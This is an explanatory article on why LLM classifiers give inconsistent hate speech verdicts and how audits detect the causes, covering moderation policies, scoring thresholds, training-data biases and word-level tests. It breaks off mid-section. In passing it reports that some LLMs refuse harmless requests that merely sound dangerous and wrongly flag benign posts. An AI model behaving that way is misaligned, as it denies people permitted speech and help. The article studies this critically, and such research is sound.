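# Why language models that moderate hate speech give inconsistent verdicts, and how audits find them

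## How a language model decides whether a post is hate speech

Content moderation means deciding which posts an online platform leaves up, hides or removes. Platforms write rules for this, usually including one against hate speech, and for years human reviewers and fairly simple automated filters applied them. Platforms now give more and more of the job to large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. An LLM that labels posts is called an LLM classifier, whether a developer trained it for moderation or a platform prompts a general model. LLM classifiers handle context better than keyword filters did, but they can also give opposite verdicts on two posts that differ by one word, and the user whose post disappeared may have no way to find out why. Researchers look for such cases with audits, in which they send a system chosen inputs and analyse the outputs.

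### What counts as hate speech

Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits direct attacks on people because of a protected characteristic. The protected characteristics are race and ethnicity, national origin, caste, religion, disability, serious disease, sex, gender identity and sexual orientation.

"You are a worthless idiot", in reply to someone's holiday photo, is abuse but not hate speech, because it doesn't mention a group. "Women are worthless idiots" aims the same insult at people because of their sex, and Meta prohibits it. The first sentence might still break another rule, since Meta's *Safety policies* treat threats and malicious behaviour towards a person as bullying. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference, which defines the categories of that company's moderation service, makes the same distinction. Its harassment category covers harassing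 language "towards any target", while its hate category covers only language based on a trait such as race or religion. "Christianity is idiotic" attacks a religion rather than its followers, so Meta leaves it up unless it is likely to contribute to imminent harm.

The exceptions are harder to apply. Meta allows users to repeat someone else's hateful words to condemn or report them, which covers much counter-speech (speech that opposes hate, often by quoting it). It also allows reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use to express pride, solidarity or familiarity. Meta may remove a post under either exception if the speaker's intention is unclear. Whether a word is allowed may therefore depend on who is speaking, which the text often does not show.

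Chance and Chang (2026) compared several moderation models in *Policy Over Purpose* and found that developers define hate differently. The hate category in Meta's Llama Guard 3 covers content that demeans or dehumanizes people for personal characteristics. Google's policy for ShieldGemma explicitly lists racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, has an undefined category for toxic language and hate speech. A friendly sentence containing a slur seems acceptable under Llama Guard's wording, but ShieldGemma's could be read to allow or prohibit it.

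### Four kinds of system

The oldest systems still in use are fine-tuned encoder classifiers. An encoder such as BERT converts a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer converts those numbers into a score for each category. Developers fine-tune the model by adjusting its weights on posts that people have already labelled. The model is never given the text of the policy. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), the policy is turned into guidelines for annotators, and developers train the classifier on the annotators' labels. A change of policy therefore requires new labels and more training.

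Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity, belongs to this pre-LLM generation. Many platforms adopted it, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer systems. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on 31 December 2026, and users who have to move elsewhere will get no direct help. Jigsaw attributes the closure to lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind.

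A platform can instead put its rules in a prompt to a general model, such as GPT-4o or Claude. It can then change its policy by editing the prompt. But the model has to interpret the rules, and written rules cannot anticipate every case. Neumann and Turk (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that a policy in a prompt can never fully govern what a model does. *Case as Judge* argues that small changes in how a policy is worded or presented can alter the decision on the same post.

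Guard models are LLMs fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a list of harms. Their outputs differ. Llama Guard 3 returns either "safe" or "unsafe" with one or more of 14 hazard categories. ShieldGemma takes a post and a written policy and returns the probability that the post violates the policy. WildGuard gives three yes-or-no answers and no category, and its makers built it mainly for conversations with chatbots, not for social media posts. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is close to a prompted general model, since the developer using it supplies the policy and gets back a label with an explanation.

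The fourth kind is the moderation endpoint, a hosted service that takes text and returns harm scores or flags. OpenAI's endpoint returns a score and a true-or-false flag for each of thirteen categories, plus an overall flag. Mistral, a French AI company, runs a similar one. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide leaves developers to enforce their own policies using the results. The provider's category definitions shape the score, so it may fit the platform's own rules badly.

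Meta is the best-documented case of a platform moving to LLMs. In its May 2025 integrity report, Meta described LLMs as "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas" (quoted in WYSU, 2025). It was also using them to clear posts that it was highly confident broke no rule. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would roll out "more advanced AI systems" for enforcement over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Meta did not call these systems LLMs, but Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) and the Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) both did. The Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has had early, confidential access to the deployment.

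The only figures on the scale of LLM moderation are second-hand. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, says that LLMs have replaced half of Meta's human review requests. Meta expects AI to handle nine in ten tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. It reportedly began with Google's Gemini and then told employees to switch to its own Muse Spark. In Meta's internal tests, LLMs made 13 percent fewer errors than human reviewers and found 10 percent more violations. Critics inside the company say that the models have blocked or hidden harmless posts and that Meta lacks good measures of their performance, which Meta disputes. It is unclear how much of this work concerns hate speech. The early results in Meta's March announcement cover scams, impersonation, sexual solicitation and hijacked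 accounts. TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report* (2025) mentions a pilot of LLMs in moderation but gives no detail.

### From post to flag

To get a verdict on a post such as "Women are worthless idiots", a platform's software first builds a prompt. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual format, which joins an instruction ("Does this post violate the policy? Answer Yes or No"), the policy, and the post. The model processes the prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Nothing in this structure prevents a word in the post from affecting the verdict more than the paragraph of policy that is supposed to govern it.

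An LLM works by predicting the next token. At the end of the prompt it assigns every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit, and a higher logit means a likelier token. For moderation only two of them matter, the logits for "Yes" and "No". Say they are 1.2 and 0.8. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the pair into a probability:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{e^{1.2}}{e^{1.2} + e^{0.8}} \approx \frac{3.32}{3.32 + 2.23} \approx 0.60$$

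Finally, the system compares this number with a threshold and flags the post if the number is higher. It flags this post at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7, even though the post, the policy and the model are the same. Chance and Chang used 0.5 for ShieldGemma, which computes its score from "Yes" and "No" logits in this way, and 0.7 for one of Perspective's scores. Commercial endpoints seem to have fixed thresholds that differ between providers, and the providers document them poorly.

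The probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, here 0.4. If someone rewords the post slightly and the "Yes" logit drops by 0.5, the probability falls to about 0.48 and the post is no longer flagged, even at the lower threshold. The same drop doesn't change the verdict on a post that started with a gap of 3.4, because its probability only falls from 0.97 to 0.95. So small influences on the score change verdicts mostly for posts near the threshold. A score of 0.60 can be read as "six in ten posts like this are hateful" only if someone has checked the scores against labelled posts and found that they match.

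General models often write their scores as text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) prompted four of them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for a numeric rating of each sentence as well as a yes-or-no verdict. A model that answers "0.8" generates the number token by token, like any other text. The number isn't calculated from the logits for "Yes" and "No", so the same model might give "Yes" a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. Written scores also tend to be coarse. The spreads that Fasching and Lelkes report for three of the general models are 0.111, 0.333 and 0.444, all multiples of one ninth, as a 1-to-10 scale would give if rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A threshold chosen for one kind of score can't be assumed to work for the other.

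Many LLM classifiers also generate a rationale, which is text that gives a reason for the verdict. That reason may not be what caused the verdict.

### Errors and over-weighting

The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable posts that the system flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of hateful posts that it misses. If a classifier reviews 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful, and flags 80 of the hateful posts and 45 of the 900 acceptable ones, its false-negative rate is 20 percent and its false-positive rate is 5 percent. Yet 45 of its 125 flags, more than a third, are on acceptable posts. Raising the threshold can remove flags from both acceptable and hateful posts, so false positives fall or stay the same, while false negatives rise or stay the same.

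Neither rate shows what caused the errors. One possible cause is over-weighting, in which a feature of the text affects the verdict more than it should under the stated policy. The feature might be a slur, a topic or an identity term (a word naming a group of people, such as "women" or "Muslims"). Suppose a certain slur adds 2 to the gap between the logits regardless of the rest of the sentence. A friendly post that would score 0.18 without the slur then scores 0.62, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 flags it.

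Whether that is over-weighting depends on the policy. If a platform bans the word in every context, the classifier is right to treat the slur as decisive. Under Meta's policy, the slur should count heavily but should not decide the verdict when the speaker is clearly using it in an empowering way or quoting it to condemn it. Without a stated policy for comparison, an auditor can show that a word has a large effect but not that the effect is too large.

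A policy can also require different verdicts for different groups. Meta prohibits the claim that members of a religion are mentally ill, but allows that claim about people on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, citing political and religious debate. Even if one objects to this rule, a classifier applies it correctly when it flags the claim about Catholics and allows it about gay people, and would make an error by giving both the same verdict.

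Karg's site *Would it stay up?* shows how a model's verdict depends on the rule it is given. The site uses one policy-reading model to judge the same test statements against 29 versions of nine platforms' hate speech rules. Karg attributes any change of verdict between versions to the change in the rule, which is a little too confident because wording alone can change a model's verdict. Karg leaves out versions that were merely reworded, but substantive revisions change the wording too. Karg does warn that the model can misread a rule, and that its verdicts don't show what platforms actually remove.

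### What "inconsistent" means

Four different things go by the name of inconsistency, and each needs its own test.

- Between groups: a system flags "Women are worthless idiots" and passes "Men are worthless idiots", though the policy protects both. The test is an identity swap, which changes only the identity term and compares the verdicts.
- Between systems: two classifiers disagree about the same sentence. Fasching and Lelkes put more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences through seven systems to measure this.
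- Between wordings: a typo or a synonym changes the verdict and leaves the meaning alone. A change of verdict after an edit that should not change it is a label flip. Edits to the wording of the policy can cause flips as well.
- Between runs or versions: the same system gives the same post a different verdict on another occasion. Chance in how the model generates text can do this, and so can an update. OpenAI has warned that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint, and that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

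If a policy requires the same verdict in two cases and a system gives different ones, at least one verdict is wrong, but the inconsistency does not show which. A system can also be consistently wrong. WildGuard, for example, flagged every reclaimed slur in Chance and Chang's test. Getting the same answer each time a test is repeated is therefore no evidence that the answer is correct.

"Inexplicable" is a separate complaint, and it can apply even to a correct verdict. In a removal notice from May 2026 (*Statement of reason details*, 2026), TikTok names its rule on harassment and bullying, restates the rule in general terms, and adds that automated measures both detected the violation and contributed to the decision. A user who gets this explanation learns which rule TikTok applied, but not which words in the post led to the removal. A fluent rationale from an LLM would look like a better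 explanation, but the user would not be much better off unless someone tested whether the stated reason led to the verdict.

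## How training turns words and topics into evidence of hate

In the earlier example of over-weighting, a slur adds 2 to the gap between the "Yes" and "No" logits. That number comes from training, not from a developer's choice. The process is easiest to follow in logistic regression on a "bag of words", a classifier far simpler than an LLM. This classifier ignores word order and gives each word in its vocabulary one weight. To score a post, it adds the weights of the post's words to a constant and converts the total into a probability.

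The total is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the post is hateful. On this scale, 10 percent is about −2.2, 50 percent is 0 and 90 percent is about 2.2. If an LLM classifier chooses only between "Yes" and "No", the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" is the log-odds of "Yes", so the numbers below can be read the same way for both kinds of system.

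### From a correlation to a weight

Suppose annotators labelled 10 percent of all training posts hateful, but 60 percent of the posts containing the word "Muslims". The difference in log-odds is

$$\ln\frac{0.60}{0.40} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90} \approx 0.41 + 2.20 \approx 2.6$$

The word ends up with roughly this weight if nothing else in the posts helps to separate the hateful ones from the acceptable ones. (Strictly, the baseline should be the rate among posts without the word, which is a little under 10 percent if the word is rare.)

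Training reaches the weight of 2.6 by correcting errors. Suppose 100 training posts contain the word, 60 hateful and 40 acceptable, and the classifier starts by giving each a 10 percent chance of being hateful. The training algorithm adjusts the weight in proportion to each error, which is the label (1 for hateful, 0 for acceptable) minus the prediction. Each hateful post pushes the weight up by 0.9 units and each acceptable post pushes it down by 0.1, for a net upward push of 50. The adjustments cancel out only when the average prediction for these posts is 60 percent, which requires a weight of 2.6.

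After training, the word multiplies the odds that a post is classed as hateful by 13.5 wherever it appears. It raises the probability for an otherwise average post from 10 percent to 60 percent, enough for the system to flag it at a threshold of 50 percent. A post inviting Muslims to a street party rises from 2 percent to 22 percent and stays up. A sarcastic but acceptable post rises from 20 percent to 77 percent, and the system flags it.

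In real data, the word is rarely the only evidence. If most of the 60 hateful posts also contain an insult that is rare in acceptable posts, training gives most of the weight to the insult and little to "Muslims". So a word can correlate with hate without getting a large weight, provided the training posts include enough examples where the word and the insult appear separately, such as friendly posts about Muslims and insults aimed at nobody in particular.

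In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) call a correlation between a word and a label genuine if one would expect the word itself, all else being equal, to help decide the label, and spurious otherwise. Their example is a classifier of film reviews that treats "Spielberg" as praise because many reviews of his films are positive. Names of ethnic groups can similarly become evidence of toxicity because people harass those groups, even though the names themselves are not toxic. Researchers call reliance on such correlations shortcut learning.

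Ordinary accuracy tests rarely expose a shortcut, because the test posts usually come from the same collection as the training posts and contain the same correlation. The 60 percent estimate for "Muslims" is a good guess about a random post from that collection that contains the word, but a poor way to judge what a particular post means.

### Where a language model departs from this picture

An LLM converts each token into a list of numbers and then revises that list, layer by layer, using the surrounding tokens. An identity term such as "Muslims" therefore has no fixed weight like 2.6, and it can add a lot to the score of one sentence and almost nothing to that of another. This often helps with friendly posts about Muslims, but the model may not use the context when the word alone already predicts the training labels well.

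An LLM also starts with associations from pretraining, when it learns to predict tokens in a huge body of text before it sees any moderation labels. A platform that prompts a general model doesn't train it on the platform's own labelled posts. Counting how often each word appears in those posts would therefore reveal very little about the prompted LLM, though it would show what a logistic regression is likely to learn from them.

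The final layer of a fine-tuned encoder often works like logistic regression, but it weighs features the model has computed from the whole post instead of individual words.

### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

The classic demonstration is *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), by Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, the developer of Perspective API. The paper is about classifiers of toxic comments, not LLMs or hate speech in the strict sense. The team trained neural networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

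The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of comments overall. In the test set, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If that proportion held throughout the data, about 58 percent of comments containing "gay" were toxic, which is close to the invented example above. The equivalent shares are about 38 percent for "homosexual" and 11 percent for "black". These shares are rough because the published frequencies are rounded. An identity term can be common without causing trouble, as "black" appeared only slightly more often in toxic comments than in comments overall.

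To test whether these frequencies affected the model's verdicts, Dixon and his colleagues changed the training data and retrained the model. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed non-toxic, that contained the over-represented terms. For each term, they added enough passages to bring its share of toxic examples into line with the whole dataset, doing this separately for different comment lengths because short comments were more often toxic. For a control model, they added 4,620 randomly chosen passages instead. They trained each version ten times, then tested all of them on 77,000 template sentences such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything".

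Dixon and colleagues measured the disparity by adding up the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate. The total fell from 74.13 for the original model to 52.94 for the rebalanced one, a drop of 29 percent. In the control it rose slightly, to 77.72. Accuracy on ordinary comments barely changed, and the disparity in false negatives also fell. The models had the same architecture and differed only in the added examples, so for this kind of network, training data has a causal effect on the verdict. However, more than two-thirds of the disparity remained, and the study doesn't establish why.

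### When the labels are the problem

Rebalancing the training data helps if the labels are right but the sample is lopsided. Two papers from 2019 found a problem that adding more examples labeled the same way would not fix. Both studied African American English, a dialect spoken by many but not all Black Americans and by some other people.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000. They used a statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in African American English. This likelihood had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one. Classifiers trained on the tweets reproduced the pattern. The one trained on the smaller collection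 labelled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent.

A correlation like this could mean that tweets in the dialect were ruder. To test the annotators' role, Sap and colleagues asked three separate groups of crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and the third was instructed to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, workers answered that the tweet could offend someone 42.5 percent of the time without this information, 33.1 percent with the dialect and 30.1 percent with the race instruction. The tweets were the same, so part of the original pattern must come from what annotators knew or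 assumed about the speaker. The experiment doesn't show which labels are right. Three-quarters of the workers described themselves as white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

This also makes the 46.3 percent hard to interpret, because Sap and colleagues calculated it against the original labels. If annotators marked harmless tweets in the dialect as offensive, the classifier's repetitions of those mistakes were counted as correct, and its true false-positive rate could be higher.

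Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, used the classifier described above, logistic regression on a bag of words and short phrases. They trained one on each of five Twitter datasets and applied it to tweets from users whose language resembled that of Black Americans ("black-aligned") or white Americans ("white-aligned"), according to a model built from location and census data. The classifier trained on the smaller of Sap's two collections labelled 4.9 percent of black-aligned tweets and 1.9 percent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech. For the larger collection, the figures were 11.1 and 6.1 percent. Even a classifier trained on data labelled by feminist and anti-racist activists called black-aligned tweets sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

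Nobody had labelled these comparison tweets for abuse, so the higher rates are not false-positive rates, and some of the gap might reflect real differences in what people wrote. Davidson and colleagues partly checked for this by comparing only tweets that contained the same keyword. Most of the gaps shrank but remained, and a few reversed. Among tweets containing "b*tch", the classifier trained on the larger collection still labelled 7.4 percent of black-aligned tweets and 2.7 percent of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

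They also point to how the tweets were collected, before anyone annotated them. Researchers usually find hateful tweets by searching for keywords, and the smaller collection began with a crowdsourced list of terms. Some of those terms are common in African American English, so the search returned too many tweets in that dialect, and annotators often marked them as offensive. A later analysis of the larger collection, *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020), found whole topics that were disproportionately associated with both the dialect and the label "abusive", so training can turn a topic, as well as a single word, into evidence of abuse.

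Sap and colleagues found strong correlations between African American English and the labels "offensive" and "abusive", but the correlations for the hate speech labels were only −0.06 and 0.14. In the smaller collection, false positives for hate speech were rarer in African American English (0.8 percent) than in white-aligned English (3.8 percent). A platform that removes only hate speech would therefore pick up less of the bias in these datasets than one that removes anything offensive.

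### Which links carry over to LLMs

A model may not use every association in its training data, and the difference between having an association in the data and using it matters more as models get better at using context. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) introduces an automated test of whether a model uses an association. An LLM proposes surface patterns in the training texts, and a statistical check keeps those that correlate with a label. A second LLM then edits the pattern out of real examples to see whether the trained classifier's prediction changes.

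They first tried this on a task unrelated to moderation, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT, an encoder from 2018, relied on nine of the ten patterns they tested. RoBERTa, a similar encoder with stronger pretraining, relied on six, so better pretraining can keep a model from relying on some shortcuts. The pattern with the strongest correlation had no reliable effect on either model.

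In toxicity detection, however, RoBERTa reacted to such patterns almost exactly as BERT did. Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned both encoders on Civil Comments, a large collection of comments from news sites, and all ten patterns affected both. Removing mentions of religion, race or sexual orientation, or of related issues such as racism, lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 to 52 percentage points. Those figures are upper bounds, because the edits often removed several patterns at once and always changed something else in the sentence. RoBERTa was also less accurate than BERT on the worst-handled combination of identity and label, at 55.7 percent against 59.0.

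Retraining only the final layer on balanced examples raised that worst-case accuracy to about 72 percent for both. Because the rest of each network stayed frozen, the gain suggests that the encoders had already computed much of the information needed to tell hostile mentions of a group from harmless ones, but that the final weights used it poorly. Debiasing can also make a model less accurate on toxic comments. Using a different debiasing method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their own patterns with a list of insults. For all eight identities, their patterns made the model more accurate on harmless comments but less accurate on toxic ones. An identity term does carry some information about toxicity in this data, so a model that learns to discount it misses more attacks.

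These models are fine-tuned encoders. An LLM goes through pretraining, then usually instruction training on example requests and answers, then safety training that discourages harmful outputs. Any of these stages could create the same sort of association, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Experimental evidence shows, at least in a small model, that pretraining text can affect hate speech verdicts. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued RoBERTa's pretraining on left-leaning or right-leaning text, from either news sites or Reddit. They then fine-tuned the models on the same hate speech data with the same settings. The models behaved significantly differently depending on which group a post targeted, but a developer comparing only total accuracy would have missed this because overall performance stayed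 about the same.

Feng and colleagues had used a classifier to remove potentially hateful content from the partisan text, so text that is not openly hateful can still influence which groups a later classifier handles well. It is uncertain how far this applies to current LLMs. RoBERTa is far smaller, and it was trained on the partisan text right before fine-tuning, whereas an LLM is trained on such text mixed with everything else and then trained further.

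If an LLM's instruction data includes moderation tasks with crowdworkers' labels, the model could plausibly learn the annotators' assumptions about dialect along with the task. Labels influence guard models more directly, because developers fine-tune these models on labelled texts. The arithmetic of the "Muslims" example should roughly apply to guard models if their labels are similarly lopsided.

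Safety training could have the same effect. If a model is trained to treat hostile examples about immigration as harmful, but its training includes few ordinary conversations about immigration, it may learn to treat the topic itself as a sign of harm. This is a reasonable guess, and it fits the fact that some LLMs refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Confirming it for a particular model would require changing the safety data and retraining, as Dixon and his colleagues did, and outsiders can't do that with a closed commercial model.

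### False alarms without offensive words

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether slurs and swear words explain most of LLMs' false positives, using comments that human annotators had judged benign. The comments came from three datasets: IsHate, labeled for hate speech; SBIC, labeled for offensiveness; and Civil Comments, labeled for toxicity and released with *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). GPT-4o-mini sorted the comments by whether they contained an offensive term. GPT-4o then answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each comment was toxic.

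| Dataset | False positives among benign comments with an offensive term | False positives among benign comments without one | Share of all false positives without an offensive term |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 3,122 of 4,264 (73%) | 1,080 of 13,605 (8%) | 26% |
| SBIC | 2,315 of 6,462 (36%) | 1,686 of 23,457 (7%) | 42% |
| Civil Comments | 674 of 1,381 (49%) | 1,589 of 28,619 (6%) | 70% |

The share of false positives that contain no offensive term ranges from 26 to 70 percent, which Wang and colleagues loosely summarise as roughly half. When they asked for a toxicity rating from 1 to 5 and counted only ratings of 4 or more, the share ranged from 15 to 52 percent. A benign comment is still far more likely to be wrongly flagged if it contains an offensive term, but most benign comments don't, so comments without one make up many of the false positives.

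The labels in the IsHate row mark whether a comment is hate speech, but the prompt asked whether it was toxic. "Yes" is a sensible answer for an insult that targets no group, so some of the 3,122 supposed errors are probably reasonable answers. In Civil Comments the labels and the question both concern toxicity, so its 70 percent figure is more trustworthy. But the prompt contained no policy and didn't define "toxic", so these results show disagreement with annotators rather than over-weighting.

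All eleven LLMs that Wang and colleagues tested on Civil Comments had higher false-positive rates when a comment contained an offensive term. The commercial models did better than the open ones, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones in the same group. GPT-3.5 Turbo called the comment "Yes you are." toxic. When asked to explain such verdicts, GPT models gave generic answers about someone wanting to belittle or insult another person, so Wang and colleagues looked for an indirect way to find out what the models associated with the comments.

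### Imagined scenarios and the topics in them

Wang and colleagues' method, Topic Association Analysis, starts with comments from Civil Comments that are under ten words long and contain no offensive terms. They collected up to 5,000 false positives from each of three models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 8B), then asked the same model who most likely wrote each comment and in what situation. For "Silence would suit you better," GPT-4 Turbo described a participant in a heated online forum debate.

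Software for finding recurring themes in text produced 17 topics from these scenarios, including politics, debate, conspiracy, the workplace and education. Wang and colleagues added eight general topics covering race, gender and the two main American political parties. An embedding model, which converts text into a list of numbers so that similar meanings get similar lists, measured how close each topic was to the original comment and to the imagined scenario. The difference is the relevance gap:

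$$g = \text{similarity(topic, scenario)} - \text{similarity(topic, comment)}$$

A positive gap means the model introduced the topic or strengthened it. The Topic Amplification Index, *I*, is the share of comments with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one, after statistical smoothing. If politics is closer to the scenario for 80 comments out of 100 and closer to the comment for the other 20, the index is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The size of each gap doesn't affect the index.

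A high index alone says little about moderation. Media, the internet, entertainment and radio scored highest, probably because the prompt asked about online comments. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure with true negatives, benign comments that the model had correctly passed, and subtracted:

$$\Delta I = I_{\text{false positives}} - I_{\text{true negatives}}$$

If politics scored 0.6 among false positives and 0.2 among true negatives, the contrast would be 0.4, meaning that political scenarios were more typical of text the model wrongly flags as hateful than of text it correctly leaves unflagged.

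Debate, conspiracy and politics had strongly positive contrasts in all three models. Workplace, healthcare and entertainment were weakly positive, and education was negative. Among the general topics, the political ones had larger contrasts than race or gender. The scenarios leaned towards Republicans more than Democrats, and towards women more than men, but the contrast for gender was small, and in Llama it was slightly more negative for women. The contrast for "black" was near zero in every model, and the contrast for "white" was below zero. Race could still affect verdicts, because the comments were short, most of them probably didn't mention race, and the contrast measures what a model adds to a comment, not how it reacts to an identity term already there.

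GPT-4 Turbo had the strongest associations with debate, conspiracy and politics, although it made only 1,210 false positives, compared with about 5,000 for each of the other two models. Llama's strongest association was with the internet, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's associations were closest to zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that more advanced models can make fewer mistakes and still have stronger biases. The comparison is shaky because each model's index is based on its own false positives, and a model that makes fewer errors may make them on more quarrelsome comments.

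That problem affects the whole contrast, because false positives and true negatives are different comments and the first group may be more hostile. One of the "benign" comments in the paper reads "Just say no to knuckle dragging hunters in 2016." Many people would call that an insult, and an argument about hunting is a natural place to find it. Here the model may have detected hostility that the annotators let pass, and then generated a setting to match. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that taking the 17 topics from the false-positive scenarios favours positive contrasts.

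### Does the topic change the verdict?

Even a clean contrast could not show that an imagined political debate caused a verdict. The model produces the scenario in a separate request, after the verdict, and Wang and colleagues are careful not to treat it as a record of how the model decided. To test for an effect, they took 5,000 random benign comments from Civil Comments and put a short introduction before each. The neutral version was "In a discussion about something, someone commented:". The others named a topic and a speaker. Each model rated the same comments under every introduction, on the 1-to-5 scale with a threshold of 4. These are the false positives per 5,000 comments, converted from the published rates:

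| Introduction | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something, someone (neutral) | 30 | 49 | 278 |
| Politics, a politician | 43 | 94 | 308 |
| Workplace, a colleague | 37 | 67 | 251 |
| Politics, a Democrat | 30 | 68 | 287 |
| Politics, a Republican | 38 | 107 | 331 |

The comments are identical in every row, so their hostility can't explain the differences. This makes the comparison better evidence than the scenario analysis that words around a comment can change its verdict. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the politician introduction nearly doubled the false positives and the Republican one more than doubled them. Both effects are clear, at more than five times their standard errors. For GPT-4 Turbo, the politician introduction added 13 false positives in 5,000, a tiny increase that is probably not due to chance.

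These results don't isolate the effect of the topic, because every introduction also changes the speaker. The last two rows have the same topic, politics, and differ only in the speaker's party, yet the Republican version produced more false positives in all three models. With a Democrat speaking, politics added nothing to GPT-4 Turbo's false positives and about as much as the workplace did to GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The speaker could explain the figures at least as well as the topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo reacted most to the three political introductions, although it had the weakest associations in the scenario analysis.

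Wang and colleagues found that supplying a political setting mattered, but they did not show that a model supplies such a setting on its own when it judges a bare comment. A more direct test would take the comments that a model had flagged and state a harmless setting for each. If the model had flagged them because it assumed a political quarrel, false positives should fall most for the comments whose imagined scenarios were political.

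### Newer models

The LLMs in that study date from 2023 and 2024, and much stronger ones had replaced them by late 2026. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (November 2026), four state-of-the-art LLM classifiers all scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy on HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate speech detection. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on hateful sentences and on acceptable ones. The classifiers' remaining errors still followed the pattern that researchers had documented in fine-tuned classifiers in 2021, including gaps in accuracy for specific identities.

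That is striking continuity for systems trained so differently. It could come from associations in the pretraining text, from annotators who made the same assumptions in both periods, or from test sentences that are hard in the same places for any system. Audits of finished models can't distinguish between these explanations because they vary only the test sentences, not the training.

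## Finding out which words drove a verdict

An auditor can test whether a particular word changed a verdict without knowing how the model came to associate the two. The simplest tests edit the post and resubmit it, which works on any system that returns a verdict, including a closed moderation endpoint. Other methods, which need the model's weights, can show how a word takes effect inside the model, but their results are easier to misread.

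### Editing the post

Suppose a system gives "These Muslims disgust me so much" a score of 0.95, and the score falls to 0.30 when someone deletes "Muslims". Researchers call this test occlusion, and they usually repeat it for every word in the post. The drop shows that the word affects this sentence's score, but not that the system over-weights the word, because the shortened sentence no longer attacks a protected group and should score lower.

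Deleting the word also leaves "These disgust me so much", which is odd English. Few such sentences appear in a classifier's training data, so the odd wording may cause part of the drop. Replacing the word avoids this, but the result then depends on the replacement. Substituting "women" tests whether the verdict depends on which group the sentence attacks, while substituting "meetings" tests whether it depends on the sentence attacking a group at all.

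### Necessity and sufficiency

In *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) distinguish two ways a word can be important to a verdict. A word is necessary to the extent that changing it changes the verdict, and sufficient to the extent that it produces the same verdict in other contexts. In "I hate women", the word "women" should have fairly high necessity, since "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but low sufficiency, since merely mentioning women is not hateful.

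The definitions can be written as probabilities. Let *f* be the classifier, *c* a random variant of the original sentence, *a* the word under test and *a′* some replacement for it. For a sentence that the classifier flags,

$$N = P\big(f(c_{a \to a'}) = \text{acceptable} \;\big|\; c \text{ contains } a,\ f(c) = \text{hateful}\big)$$

$$S = P\big(f(c_{a' \to a}) = \text{hateful} \;\big|\; c \text{ contains } a',\ f(c) = \text{acceptable}\big)$$

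A word's necessity, *N*, is how often replacing it in flagged variants removes the flag. Its sufficiency, *S*, is how often adding it to unflagged variants that lack it gets them flagged.

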